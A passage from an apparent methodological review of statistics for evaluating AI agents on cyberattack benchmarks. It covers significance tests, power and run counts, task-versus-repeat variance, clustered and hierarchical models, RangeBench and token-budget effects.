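Most of the 37 are chi-squared tests, which compare the observed counts with those one would expect if both models had the same success rate. Claude listed the contents of the file store in 61 runs and Qwen in 79. Together they succeeded in 140 of 200 runs, so two equally able models would be expected to have 70 successes and 30 failures each. All four observed counts differ from these by 9. The test statistic squares each deviation, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

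χ² = 2 × 9²/70 + 2 × 9²/30 = 7.7

This corresponds to p = 0.005. Erdem reports p = 0.009, which matches the test with Yates' correction. The correction reduces each deviation by half a run, from 9 to 8.5, to allow for counts being whole numbers. The effect size, Cohen's h, is 0.40.

The Holm-Bonferroni method then adjusts for the number of tests. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by 37, the next by 36 and so on. Any adjusted value lower than the one before it is raised to match. If the evaluator calls a difference significant only when its adjusted value is below 0.05, the chance of any false alarm among the 37 tests stays below 5%. The file-store comparison had the 32nd smallest p-value, which was multiplied by 6 to give an adjusted value of 0.052. The older and simpler Bonferroni method would have multiplied it by 37, giving 0.32.

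Of the 37 differences, 31 remained significant after the adjustment. Only the file-store comparison lost its significance through the adjustment, so Erdem treats it as not significant. Without Yates' correction, however, its adjusted p-value would be about 0.04, just below the significance threshold.

Erdem counted the tests in the published tables, which cover the measures that the paper highlights. The full analysis contains 66 tests, and adjusting for all of them could have raised the multiplier but not lowered it.

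The adjustment does not change the estimated difference, which is 18 points with a 95% interval from 5 to 30. Readers learn more from that interval than from whether the adjusted p-value is 0.04 or 0.052. They also need to know that the outage lowered Claude's count.

### Are thirty runs enough?

Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target, arguing that 30 runs per arm give about 80% power to detect an h of 0.8. By Cohen's rule of thumb, an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The standard formula gives 15.7/0.8², or about 25 runs per arm, so 30 would be slightly more than enough.

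The paper's first example of such a difference is 50% against 19%, but these rates have an h of only 0.67. The approximate power for n runs per arm is

power ≈ Φ( h · √(n/2) − 1.96 )

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the value in brackets. For h = 0.67 and n = 30, the value is 0.63 and the power 74%. Reaching 80% would take about 36 runs per arm. An h of 0.8 corresponds to 50% against 14%. The paper's second example, 75% against 35%, is sound, with an h of 0.83.

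Yates' correction makes the test stricter, so distinguishing 50% from 14% takes about 30 runs per arm instead of 25. Erdem's recommendation therefore fits the version of the test that the study seems to have used. The correction also lowers the power in the first example, 50% against 19%, to roughly 64%.

Medium differences need far more runs. Detecting a difference of h = 0.5, such as 50% against 26%, with 80% power takes about 63 runs per arm. With 30 runs per arm, power is 49%, so an evaluator would miss about half of such differences. Erdem acknowledges this and suggests closer to 100 runs for studies of medium effects.

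The following table shows what the recommendation would mean at the study's observed rates of full success. It uses the uncorrected formula and treats those rates as the true ones.

| Pair | Cohen's h | Runs per arm for 80% power | Power with 30 runs | Power with 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 85%, Qwen 25% | 1.30 | 10 | over 99% | over 99% |
| Claude 61%, Qwen 25% | 0.75 | 29 | 82% | over 99% |
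| Gemini 85%, GPT-4o-mini 56% | 0.66 | 37 | 72% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini 56%, Qwen 25% | 0.64 | 38 | 70% | over 99% |
| Gemini 85%, Claude 61% | 0.55 | 52 | 57% | 97% |
| Claude 61%, GPT-4o-mini 56% | 0.10 | about 1,520 | 7% | 11% |

Thirty runs per model would have reached 80% power for only two of the six pairs. One hundred runs were more than enough for five of the pairs but far too few for the sixth.

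These calculations also assume a single comparison. An evaluator who plans to compare all six pairs and uses the Bonferroni method to limit false positives needs about 97 runs per arm to detect a medium difference, instead of 63. Higher power also requires more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting their two-point improvement with 95% power takes 15 passes through their benchmark instead of 9. The same increase in power would raise the 63 runs to 104.

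Thirty runs is thus a reasonable minimum for a study that looks only for large differences. It is also reasonable for describing a single agent, since 15 successes in 30 runs give a Wilson interval from 33% to 67%. Thirty is too low as a general rule, so an evaluator should first decide what size of difference would matter and then calculate the number of runs needed to detect it.

### Differences between the models' test conditions

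Erdem writes that the mostly separate confidence intervals confirm "genuine model-level effects rather than sampling noise". The intervals make chance an unlikely explanation for the differences. But the models ran under different conditions, and more runs under those conditions would measure the differences more precisely without showing whether the models or the conditions caused them.

| Pair | Same temperature | Same rule for conversation history | Same server instance |
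|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and GPT-4o-mini | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude and Qwen | No | No | Yes |
| Claude and Gemini | No | Yes | No |
| Claude and GPT-4o-mini | No | Yes | No |
| Qwen and Gemini | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen and GPT-4o-mini | Yes | No | No |

Erdem meant to run every model at a temperature of 0.3, but the harness did not send the setting to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the company's default of 1.0. Erdem discovered this in a later audit of the code, and argues that the success rates remain comparable because temperature does not consistently raise or lower them. That may be true, but the study includes no runs of Claude at 0.3 to test it. Even for the models that ran at 0.3, the setting was only nominally the same, since each provider defines its own temperature scale and samples tokens in its own way.

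Erdem was more cautious about comparing how varied the runs were, and left Claude out of those comparisons. *Agentic Security* (2026) argues that lowering the temperature has only a modest effect on this variety. If a run consists of L decisions, and each has a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way again, the probability that two runs match throughout is at most κ^L. With 50 decisions and κ = 95%, this upper limit is about 8%. Lowering the temperature raises κ a little, but leaving fewer decisions to the model reduces L, which has a much larger effect.

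Erdem's data fit this argument. In 100 runs at a temperature of 0.3, GPT-4o-mini went through the phases of the attack in 98 different sequences, and its 56 successful runs took 56 different paths. Claude produced only 28 sequences in 100 runs at a temperature of 1.0. The outage had cut 32 of those runs down to nearly identical fragments, but the other 68 still produced at most 28 sequences. The difference in temperature cannot explain why GPT-4o-mini varied more, because Claude's temperature was higher.

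Differences in conversation history make it harder to explain why only some models reused passwords. Qwen kept the whole history of each run, while the other three models saw only the opening instructions and about the last five exchanges. Qwen tried to log in remotely with passwords from the file store in 57 runs, GPT-4o-mini did so in 49, and Claude and Gemini never did. A model can hardly reuse a password it no longer sees, so the short history may have kept Claude and Gemini from trying. But GPT-4o-mini had the same short history, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The order of attack probably matters too, because Qwen and GPT-4o-mini usually began with the file store and had the passwords before they reached the remote login, whereas Claude and Gemini usually began with the web shop. More runs under the existing rules could not separate these explanations, but an experiment that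 gave every model the same history could.

Claude and Qwen attacked one server instance, and Gemini and GPT-4o-mini attacked another. Erdem built both from the same configuration files, so using two instances seems unlikely to have had a large effect, although differences in network delay or load could have affected commands near the harness's time limit. The schedule is a more serious problem. Each model made its 100 runs in a separate block between 26 and 29 March, so anything that changed over those days could look like a difference between models. All of Claude's runs took place within seven hours that coincided with the outage at Anthropic, which could only have affected Claude. If Erdem had spread all four models' runs over the whole period in random order, fewer of Claude's would probably have fallen within the outage, and changes in the shared equipment would have affected every model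 about equally.

Gemini and GPT-4o-mini are the only two models run with the same temperature, history rule and server instance, so they give the study's cleanest comparison. Gemini's full-success rate was 29 points higher, with a 95% sampling interval from 17 to 40. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size depends on the cap of 25 iterations. A higher cap would not have affected the runs that ended by themselves, but up to 23 of GPT-4o-mini's failures and up to 7 of Gemini's could have become successes, which means the gap could have been anywhere from 6 to 36 points. The sampling interval does not account for this, because all 200 runs had the same cap.

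The four models also shared a single target, which offered three services with simple, well-known weaknesses. Suppose an agent's success rate averages 50% across servers of this kind, with a standard deviation of 20 points between servers. Ten runs on one server would estimate that average with a standard error of about 25 points. A hundred runs on the same server would only reduce the error to about 21 points.

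## Many tasks or many repeats: the joint testing exercise and RangeBench

An evaluator with a fixed number of runs can repeat one task many times, as Erdem did with a single server, or attempt many tasks once each. In separate evaluations published in 2026, a group of government institutes ran two models ten times on each of 119 CTF tasks, while a team based mainly at Peking University ran four models once per test condition on each of 1,148 generated ranges. The better way to divide the runs depends on how much success varies from task to task and from run to run, and on whether the evaluator wants to describe those particular tasks or others like them.

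### Ten runs on each of 119 tasks

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by an international network of AI safety institutes and similar government bodies. AISI led the cyber part and ran the tests with the EU AI Office and Australia. The participants were more interested in testing methods than in the two openly released models they tested, which they call Model E and Model F.

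The tasks came from two public CTF collections: Cybench, with 40 professional-level tasks, and InterCode, with 79 tasks that proved much easier. In the baseline, each model attempted each task ten times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run, a temperature of 0.7 and tools for running shell commands and Python programs. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

Model E's average score on InterCode fell by 39% between the lowest temperature, 0.55, and the highest, 1.15, although it tried a wider variety of commands. Model F's success rate hardly changed. (The report's closing list of findings swaps the two models, but its detailed results consistently show the decline in Model E.) Other settings may explain the difference. The institutes let Model E sample from all possible tokens, but restricted Model F to the 64 most likely tokens and to the smallest group of likely tokens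 that covers 95% of the probability. This restriction removes many of the unlikely tokens that a high temperature would otherwise make available, so the exercise does not establish whether Model F itself is less sensitive to temperature.

Removing the shell tools or the Python tool lowered success rates only slightly. The models worked around the missing tools, for example by running Python from the shell, but used many more tokens to do so. Without the Python tool, Model E used 604 million more tokens on InterCode.

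The institutes tested two alternative prompts at a temperature of 1.0, and neither helped compared with a baseline at the same temperature. One asked the model to reason explicitly in steps, and the other combined step-by-step reasoning with a worked example.

| Model and task set | Baseline prompt | Explicit reasoning | With a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E, InterCode | 67.5% | 62.0% | 62.8% |
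| Model F, InterCode | 56.5% | 55.6% | 50.8% |
| Model E, Cybench | 10.5% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| Model F, Cybench | 8.2% | | 7.7% |

Model F succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks (57%), and Model E did so on 39 (49%). A single run per task would not have shown this variation, because each task would have been recorded as either solved or unsolved.

### Variance between tasks and within tasks

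Suppose an agent has a true success probability pᵢ on task i. Tasks differ in difficulty, so pᵢ varies between tasks, with variance σ_B². Results also vary between runs of the same task. A single pass-or-fail result has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of this over all tasks is the within-task variance, σ_W².

If the evaluator runs a task K times and averages the results, the within-task part shrinks to σ_W²/K. The between-task part stays the same, because repeating a task doesn't make it any more typical. The average for one task therefore has a variance of σ_B² + σ_W²/K. Averaging over T independently chosen tasks divides all of this by T:

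Var(mean score) = σ_B²/T + σ_W²/(TK)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same decomposition for question-and-answer benchmarks. More tasks reduce both terms, while more runs per task reduce only the second. Only the second term applies when estimating success on this fixed set of tasks.

A benchmark of 40 tasks, the size of Cybench, might have a between-task variance of 0.10 and a within-task variance of 0.15. For yes-or-no results, the two variances sum to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate, so an agent with these values succeeds half the time.

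| Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error for tasks of this kind | Standard error for these 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.079 | 0.061 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.066 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.057 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| Unlimited | | 0.050 | 0 |

The evaluator cannot reduce the standard error for similar tasks below 5 percentage points by repeating the 40 tasks, no matter how many times she does it. If she used the same 400 runs on 400 different tasks, it would be 2.5 points. When new tasks cost nothing, one run per task gives the most precise average.

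New cyber tasks do cost something, though. If preparing a task costs c_task and each run costs c_run, the number of runs per task that gives the smallest variance for a given budget is

K = √( (σ_W²/σ_B²) × (c_task/c_run) )

With the variances from the example, K is √(1.5 × 50), or about nine, if a task costs as much as 50 runs. It falls to about two if a task costs as much as two runs.

The InterCode results give a rough idea of realistic variances. A task adds nothing to the estimated within-task variance if all ten runs have the same outcome, and at most 0.28 if outcomes are mixed, which happens when five runs succeed and five fail. Model F had mixed outcomes on 57% of its tasks, so its estimated within-task variance is at most 0.16. Model E's is at most 0.14. The 0.15 in the example is close to these maximums. The real values were probably lower, because most mixed tasks will not have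 split evenly, and repeats would then have helped even less.

An evaluator need not repeat every task equally often. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents software that stops repeating a task once the interval for its success rate is narrow enough, and *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends allocating further runs in a similar way. This saves runs on tasks with stable outcomes. Because tasks then receive unequal numbers of runs, the evaluator should compute a success rate for each task before averaging. Otherwise, the least predictable tasks will dominate the overall score because they are run most often.

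### Did the uncertainty level off after five runs?

Seah and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five runs per task and then levelled off, with no significant further reduction by ten runs. Whether it should level off depends on whether the bootstrap they used for their 95% intervals resampled tasks, runs or both, which they do not state.

If the bootstrap drew new sets of tasks, the formula predicts a plateau. In the example, going from five to ten runs per task reduces the standard error from 0.057 to 0.054 (6%), which would be hard to see in a chart. If the bootstrap kept the tasks fixed and resampled only the runs, the standard error should have continued to fall, from 0.027 to 0.019 (29%).

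The plateau could also be an artefact of what the chart plots, the "standard deviation of the success rate" over attempts. If this means the spread among the scores of single passes through the benchmark, its estimate settles near the true value as passes accumulate rather than shrinking towards zero. The curve could then level off while the average score was still becoming more precise.

Five runs per task may therefore be enough to estimate how well a model does on tasks like those in InterCode. But the exercise mainly aimed to compare settings on the same tasks, so the fixed-task column is more relevant, and the second five runs were worth doing.

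### Repeated runs as clusters

Runs of the same task tend to have similar results, since an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. Statisticians call a group of related results a cluster. Treating the example's 40 tasks with ten runs each as 400 independent results would give a standard error of √(0.25/400), or 2.5 points, less than half the correct value of 5.4.

Clustered standard errors correct for the resemblance. If sᵢ is the result of run i, s̄ the average of all n results and SE the ordinary standard error, then

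SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs from the same cluster. The product is positive when both runs lie on the same side of the average and negative when they lie on opposite sides. If runs within a task agree no more often than runs from different tasks, the products roughly cancel and the correction disappears.

With K runs in every cluster, the correction multiplies the ordinary standard error by about

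√( 1 + (K − 1)ρ )

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. In the example ρ is 0.10/0.25, or 0.4, so with ten runs per task the factor is √4.6, or 2.1. The 400 runs provide as much information about tasks of this kind as 87 independent results.

Miller found corrections of a similar size in language benchmarks whose questions come in groups. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times for MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into many languages. Miller measured the threefold figure on different questions about shared passages, but *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for comparing models, cites it as the effect of sampling the same item repeatedly. For repeated runs of single tasks, a factor that large would take at least ten runs per task even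 if all the runs of a task always agreed, and 22 with the example's correlation of 0.4.

Clustered errors work well with several dozen clusters or more. InterCode has 79, but AISI's two ranges would be far too few.

### Hierarchical models

Clustered errors adjust the uncertainty of an average. Hierarchical models describe the structure of the data directly, with separate terms for tasks, agents and settings. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present AISI's version, which the joint exercise used. A simple model of this type is

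ln( p / (1 − p) ) = baseline + agent effect + setting effect + task effect

where p is the probability of success. The left-hand side is the log-odds, a scale without upper or lower limits, so the effects can add up freely without pushing p below 0 or above 1. The model treats the task effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates how widely that distribution spreads.

This lets the estimate for one task borrow information from the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. An approximation on the ordinary probability scale shows how it works. The estimate for a task is a weighted average of its own success rate and the overall rate, and its own rate receives the weight

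w = σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_W²/K)

The fewer runs a task has, the closer its estimate stays to the overall rate. Suppose the overall rate is 50% and the variance is 0.10 between tasks and 0.15 between runs of the same task. After one run w is 0.4, so a task with one success in one run gets an estimate of 70%. After ten runs w is 0.87, so a task with ten successes in ten runs gets 93%.

HiBayES is also Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different values of each effect are, and updates it with the data. The result is a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and the prior are right. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method especially for evaluations with fewer than about 20 results, where the usual approximations fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* documentation says that evaluators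 should explore and understand their data before using the software.

The best-fitting statistical model in the joint exercise grouped tasks by benchmark, of which there were two, and included effects for the token limit, prompt, tools and temperature. It also allowed temperature to affect Models E and F differently. The benchmark had the largest effect. Model E tended to do better than Model F, although their credible intervals overlapped slightly. Temperature affected Model E, but the prompts and tools had no significant effects.

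A simpler calculation casts doubt on the result for prompts. Model E's score on InterCode dropped by 5.5 points with the explicit-reasoning prompt. Its scores on single passes through the 79 tasks had a standard deviation of 4.5 points with this prompt and varied less with the baseline prompt, so the difference between two ten-pass averages has a standard error of at most √2 × 4.5/√10, or 2.0 points. The drop is therefore at least 2.7 standard errors on these 79 tasks.

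That is suggestive but not conclusive. The drop is one of the two largest among eight comparisons (two prompts, two models and two benchmarks), and a Bonferroni correction for eight tests raises its p-value from 0.007 to about 0.055. The hierarchical model apparently estimated one effect per prompt across both models and both benchmarks, and this averaging can hide a drop that occurs mainly in one of the four model-benchmark combinations. The lack of a significant effect is therefore weak evidence that prompts do not matter, and Seah and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals remain wide.

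*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with ordinary confidence intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. The study used different amounts of data to estimate the effect of reasoning on performance on an agent benchmark. The hierarchical estimates were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. This stability is useful when runs are expensive, but it does not establish accuracy, because a prior and partial pooling both stabilise estimates when data are scarce, even if the estimates are wrong.

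### One run on each of 1,148 ranges

Large sets of ranges have been rare because experts usually design each network by hand. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated this work. The system drew from a pool of 239 environments, each with one known vulnerability, and combined them into networks where an attacker must compromise three machines in order. An agent with working attack instructions then tried each network, and the system kept those the agent could complete.

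The resulting benchmark, RangeBench, has 1,148 ranges. They represent 287 different attack chains, each in four versions with about 7, 12, 31 or 50 visible machines. The four versions of a chain have the same vulnerabilities and differ only in their background systems.

The team tested four models at three levels of information, with one run for each combination of model, range and information level. That makes 13,776 runs, each limited to one hour and 300 turns.

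| Model | Entry address and goal | Plus network layout | Plus services, vulnerabilities and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

Even when given the most information, agents often stalled partway through the chain. Kimi-K3 compromised the first machine in 73.8% of runs and completed the whole chain in 55.7%. GPT-5.6-Luna's rates were 44.3% and 23.5%.

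Jiang and colleagues state that their results describe the success rate of single runs across the whole benchmark "rather than within-task sampling variance". This scope is right for the design, because one run per range gives a precise average but cannot distinguish a model that always completes the same 56% of ranges from one that has a 56% chance on every range. The two models would have very different pass@10 scores.

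Running the models at temperature zero does not avoid this problem. Three of the four models ran at zero, and Kimi-K3 ran at 1, the lowest setting its provider allowed. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so may only move variance from within tasks to between them. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a between-task variance of 1/12. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1 and the between-task variance rises to 1/4. Repeats of a question then always agree, but a score from one answer per question is just as uncertain as before.

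A second run of each range would show how much of the variance is within tasks and how much is between them. If the two runs disagree on a share d of the ranges, the within-task variance is d/2. For example, if Kimi-K3's runs disagreed on 20% of ranges, the within-task variance would be 0.10 and the between-task variance about 0.15. Jiang and colleagues collected two runs of Kimi-K3 per range at the highest information level, for a set of training data, but they do not report how often the two agreed.

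### Comparing agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task. Subtracting one agent's result from the other's removes the difficulty that both faced, so a set with unusually hard tasks does not distort the comparison. If r is the correlation between the two agents' results across tasks, the standard error of the difference is

SE(paired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B )

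If the two standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation r. Miller states that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives a reduction by half, to 1/12. He repeats the error in his sample-size example, where he calculates that detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions. The correct number is 727.

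Pairing also makes repeated runs more valuable. Suppose two agents attempt the 40 example tasks, and their true success rates on the tasks have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of their difference is then

√( (2 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.8) + 2 × 0.15/K) / 40 )

The standard error of the paired comparison is 9.2 points with one run per task, 5.0 with five and 4.2 with ten. An unpaired analysis would give 11.2, 8.1 and 7.6 points. Pairing cancels most of the between-task variance, so variation between runs of the same task makes up a larger share of what remains. Going from five runs to ten therefore reduces the standard error by 16%, compared with 6% in the unpaired analysis.

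When each agent has only one run per task, tasks on which both succeed or both fail contribute nothing to the difference between them. At the highest information level of RangeBench, GLM-5.2 led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 5 points, or about 57 ranges. The standard error of this lead depends on the number of ranges on which exactly one of the two models succeeded, which the published success rates do not determine. If that number was 300, the lead is 57/√300, or 3.3 standard errors. If the models' results were unrelated, the number would be about 550 and the lead would be 2.4 standard errors.

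RangeBench also uses matching within a single model. Each chain appears in four network sizes, so comparing small and large networks holds the vulnerabilities constant. Success fell by 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points from the smallest size to the largest in all four models. Kimi-K3 dropped from 60.8% to 50.2%. The standard error of that drop would be 4.1 points if the results were treated as unpaired, and 2.9 points if they were paired and had a correlation of 0.5 between the two sizes. The four models' declines are not independent, however, because all the models faced the same ranges.

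Some of the variation remains after pairing because one agent may be better at web applications and another at industrial equipment. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement research that began in education, separates this interaction from the overall differences between agents and between tasks. In the simplest design its reliability coefficient is

G = V_agent / ( V_agent + V_interaction/T )

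where V_agent is the variance between agents and T the number of tasks. Task difficulty does not appear, because it affects all agents alike and does not change their ranking. An evaluator first estimates the variances in a pilot and then calculates how many tasks would give a reliable ranking.

Ho tried this in a Stanford course project, *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*. Four models each attempted two simulated targets, a business website and a water-treatment plant, and received a score for avoiding disruption and risky actions. Differences between models accounted for 75.0% of the variance, the interaction between model and target for 22.2%, and differences between targets for 2.8%. G was 0.87 with two targets and, given the same variances, would be 0.77 with one and 0.94 with five.

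Those figures come from only eight runs. The standard F-test for a difference between the models gives p = 0.06, so even the largest share is uncertain. Ho ran each combination of model and target only once. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, an agent that is particularly weak on one task then can't be distinguished from one that was unlucky on it. The 22.2% therefore mixes interaction with run-to-run chance. Eight more runs, one for each combination, would have begun to separate the two.

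RangeBench has the same limitation on a much larger scale. Its many ranges average out both the interaction between model and range and the chance variation in single runs, so the overall comparison between models can still be precise. But a reader cannot tell from one failed run whether a model has trouble with that particular range.

### Ranges from one generator

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent draws from a wider population. RangeBench violates that assumption in several ways. Most obviously, its 1,148 ranges contain only 287 attack chains, each used in four network sizes. An agent that cannot exploit a chain's vulnerabilities in the smallest network will probably fail in the three larger ones too.

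The construction data suggest that this dependence is strong. The system built 460 chains in four sizes, or 1,840 candidates. Of these, 1,148 reportedly passed the final test, leaving 287 complete groups of four. If 1,148 counts every candidate that passed, then the four versions of each chain either all passed or all failed.

GLM-5.2's five-point lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much less certain if the four versions also tend to agree in the evaluation.

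| Assumption about the ranges | Standard error of the lead, unpaired | Standard error, paired with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,148 are independent | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| The four versions of a chain always agree | 4.1 points | 2.9 points |

The lead could be from 1.2 to 3.5 standard errors, depending on the assumptions. The correct figure lies between the two rows, because success rates fell as networks grew, so a model's results on the four versions of a chain cannot always have agreed. A better analysis would add up each model's successes on the four versions of each chain and compare the models across the 287 totals. Kimi-K3's lead over GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead over GPT-5.6-Luna are larger, and both exceed three standard errors even under the least favourable assumptions in the table.

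Chains also share parts. The 287 chains have three vulnerable machines each, and the system filled these 861 places with 213 vulnerability environments. Each environment appears in about four chains and 16 ranges on average. A model that cannot exploit one environment is likely to fail in every range that contains it. The ranges also share five network templates, and an agent that handles one template badly may lose points across a large part of the benchmark.

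Grouping the results by chain does not correct for these links, because each range belongs to three vulnerability environments. A hierarchical model could include a separate effect for each environment and each template. It could estimate the variance between the 213 environments reasonably well, but with only five templates, the variance between templates would remain very uncertain, even with another thousand ranges generated from the same parts.

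In the last step of construction, an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro tested all the candidate ranges, and the benchmark includes only those the agent could complete with instructions. When Jiang and colleagues had Kimi-K3 retry 150 of the rejected candidates, it completed 12 (8%), so another validator would have accepted a somewhat different set. They therefore limit their claims to the ranges that passed this procedure, all of which are linear chains of publicly known vulnerabilities in container-based networks.

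A standard error of two or three points on RangeBench describes how precisely one can predict success on further ranges from the same generator. It does not apply to a network built another way, such as The Last Ones, which Kimi K3 completed in one of ten runs.

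## Token budgets and the cost of a success

A token budget is the maximum number of tokens that a model may use in one run. A run that reaches this limit counts as a failure, even if the agent would have succeeded a little later, so every success rate is specific to the budget used. The budget was 2.5 million tokens in the joint exercise and 100 million on The Last Ones. Success rates also leave out the cost of the attempts, which matters for judging whether an attacker could afford them.

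### Results at 50 million tokens

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, published an experiment on whether the usual limits are too low, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private task collection. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each consisting of one call to the model and the resulting action.

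Success rates kept rising as the budget grew, especially for the newer models. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The success rate increased roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

s(B) ≈ a + b · log₂ B

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The token budget doubles 4.6 times over that range, so the success rate rises by 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If that trend continued, a 50% success rate would take about 660 million tokens. The gains must eventually shrink because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, so it is safer to apply the trend within the tested range than beyond it.

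A single run was fairly cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60, while Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easier tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. The expense comes from the number of runs, since five runs on each of 100 tasks cost $5,000 at $10 per run.

AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help, but too small to estimate success rates precisely. More runs could shift the curves and their plateaus. The 8% figure is also uncertain, and AISI does not say how many tasks it is based on. If it is based on 50 tasks, 8% is four tasks, and the Wilson interval runs from 3% to 19%.

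Larger token budgets do not help every model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that, in the joint testing exercise, doubling Model E's token limit from 2.5 to 5 million barely changed its success rate, even though the model reached its limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench. McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may instead come from the harness, if a cap on turns or a timeout stops runs before they can use the extra tokens.

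An evaluator could also spend 50 million tokens on 25 separate runs of 2 million each. If the model in AISI's example had a 5% chance of solving any task in each short run, 25 short runs would solve a given task 72% of the time, compared with 30% for one long run. The short runs would do much worse if successes were concentrated on certain tasks, as in the programming tests by Bjarnason and colleagues. AISI's late solutions suggest that some tasks need long runs. But with few repeats, an evaluator can't rule out that a task first solved after 30 million tokens could also be solved in a lucky short run.

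AISI later extended its tests to software engineering, mathematics, academic tasks and healthcare. It concluded that the estimated speed of progress also depends partly on the token budget the evaluator chooses, The Decoder reports. Some evaluators choose a low budget on purpose. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, cites AISI's explanation that it kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens in one analysis because models otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate how long a task they could handle. A low limit can help distinguish strong models, but it gives a poor estimate of what they can do.

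### A success curve from one set of runs

An evaluator does not need separate runs for every budget. If an agent reaches the goal after 8 million tokens, the run would have failed with a budget of 5 million and succeeded with 10 million. Once she has recorded when each success occurred, she can calculate the success rate at any smaller budget B:

ŝ(B) = (runs that succeed within B tokens) / n

The points on this curve are correlated, because they come from the same runs. Let s₁ be the true success rate at a smaller budget and s₂ the rate at a larger one. The correlation between the two estimates is

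√( s₁(1 − s₂) / (s₂(1 − s₁)) )

A success at one token budget remains a success at all larger ones, so the curve of success rate against budget can't fall, and a few lucky early successes raise it at every larger budget. If the success rates at two budgets are 30% and 40%, the estimates of them from the same runs have a correlation of 0.80. A smooth curve with twenty points is based on no more runs than a single point would be.

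Measuring two budgets on the same runs makes their results correlated, which gives a more precise estimate of the benefit of the larger budget. Suppose 30 of 100 runs succeed within 10 million tokens and another 10 succeed between 10 and 20 million. The gain is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3.0 points. Using a separate set of 100 runs for each budget would give a standard error of 6.7 points.

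A Wilson interval at each budget is valid for that budget alone. To get a band that contains the whole true curve with 95% confidence, an evaluator can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which extends the band √(ln 40/(2n)) above and below the measured curve, where n is the number of runs. This distance is 14 percentage points with 100 runs and 43 with ten, so ten runs leave the shape of the curve largely unknown.

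### Agents that know their limit

Cutting long runs short after the fact assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller budget. METR points out that this holds only if the agent's actions depend on what has happened so far and not on expectations about what will happen later. An agent told it has 2 million tokens may try the quickest attack first, while one told it has 50 million may explore the network. In that case, the first 2 million tokens of the longer run don't show how the agent would behave with a budget of 2 million.

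METR would ideally tell agents their budget, because this could help them use it well, but says it is unclear how much difference it makes in practice. Results from other studies are mixed. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when given no special information about its budget, averaged 13.8 searches with a budget of 30 tool calls and 14.2 with a budget of 100. Agents given that information changed their strategy and did better.

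In a different field, *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) found no clear effect from what an agent is told about its token budget. When the researchers doubled the enforced budget but left the old figure in the instructions, the agent passed all four runs, compared with 1 of 8 under the smaller budget. When they added the number of remaining tokens to every tool result, it passed 12 of 16 runs, compared with 14 of 24 without this notice. The difference is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from 13 points worse to 41 points better, so the notice may still have had a large effect.

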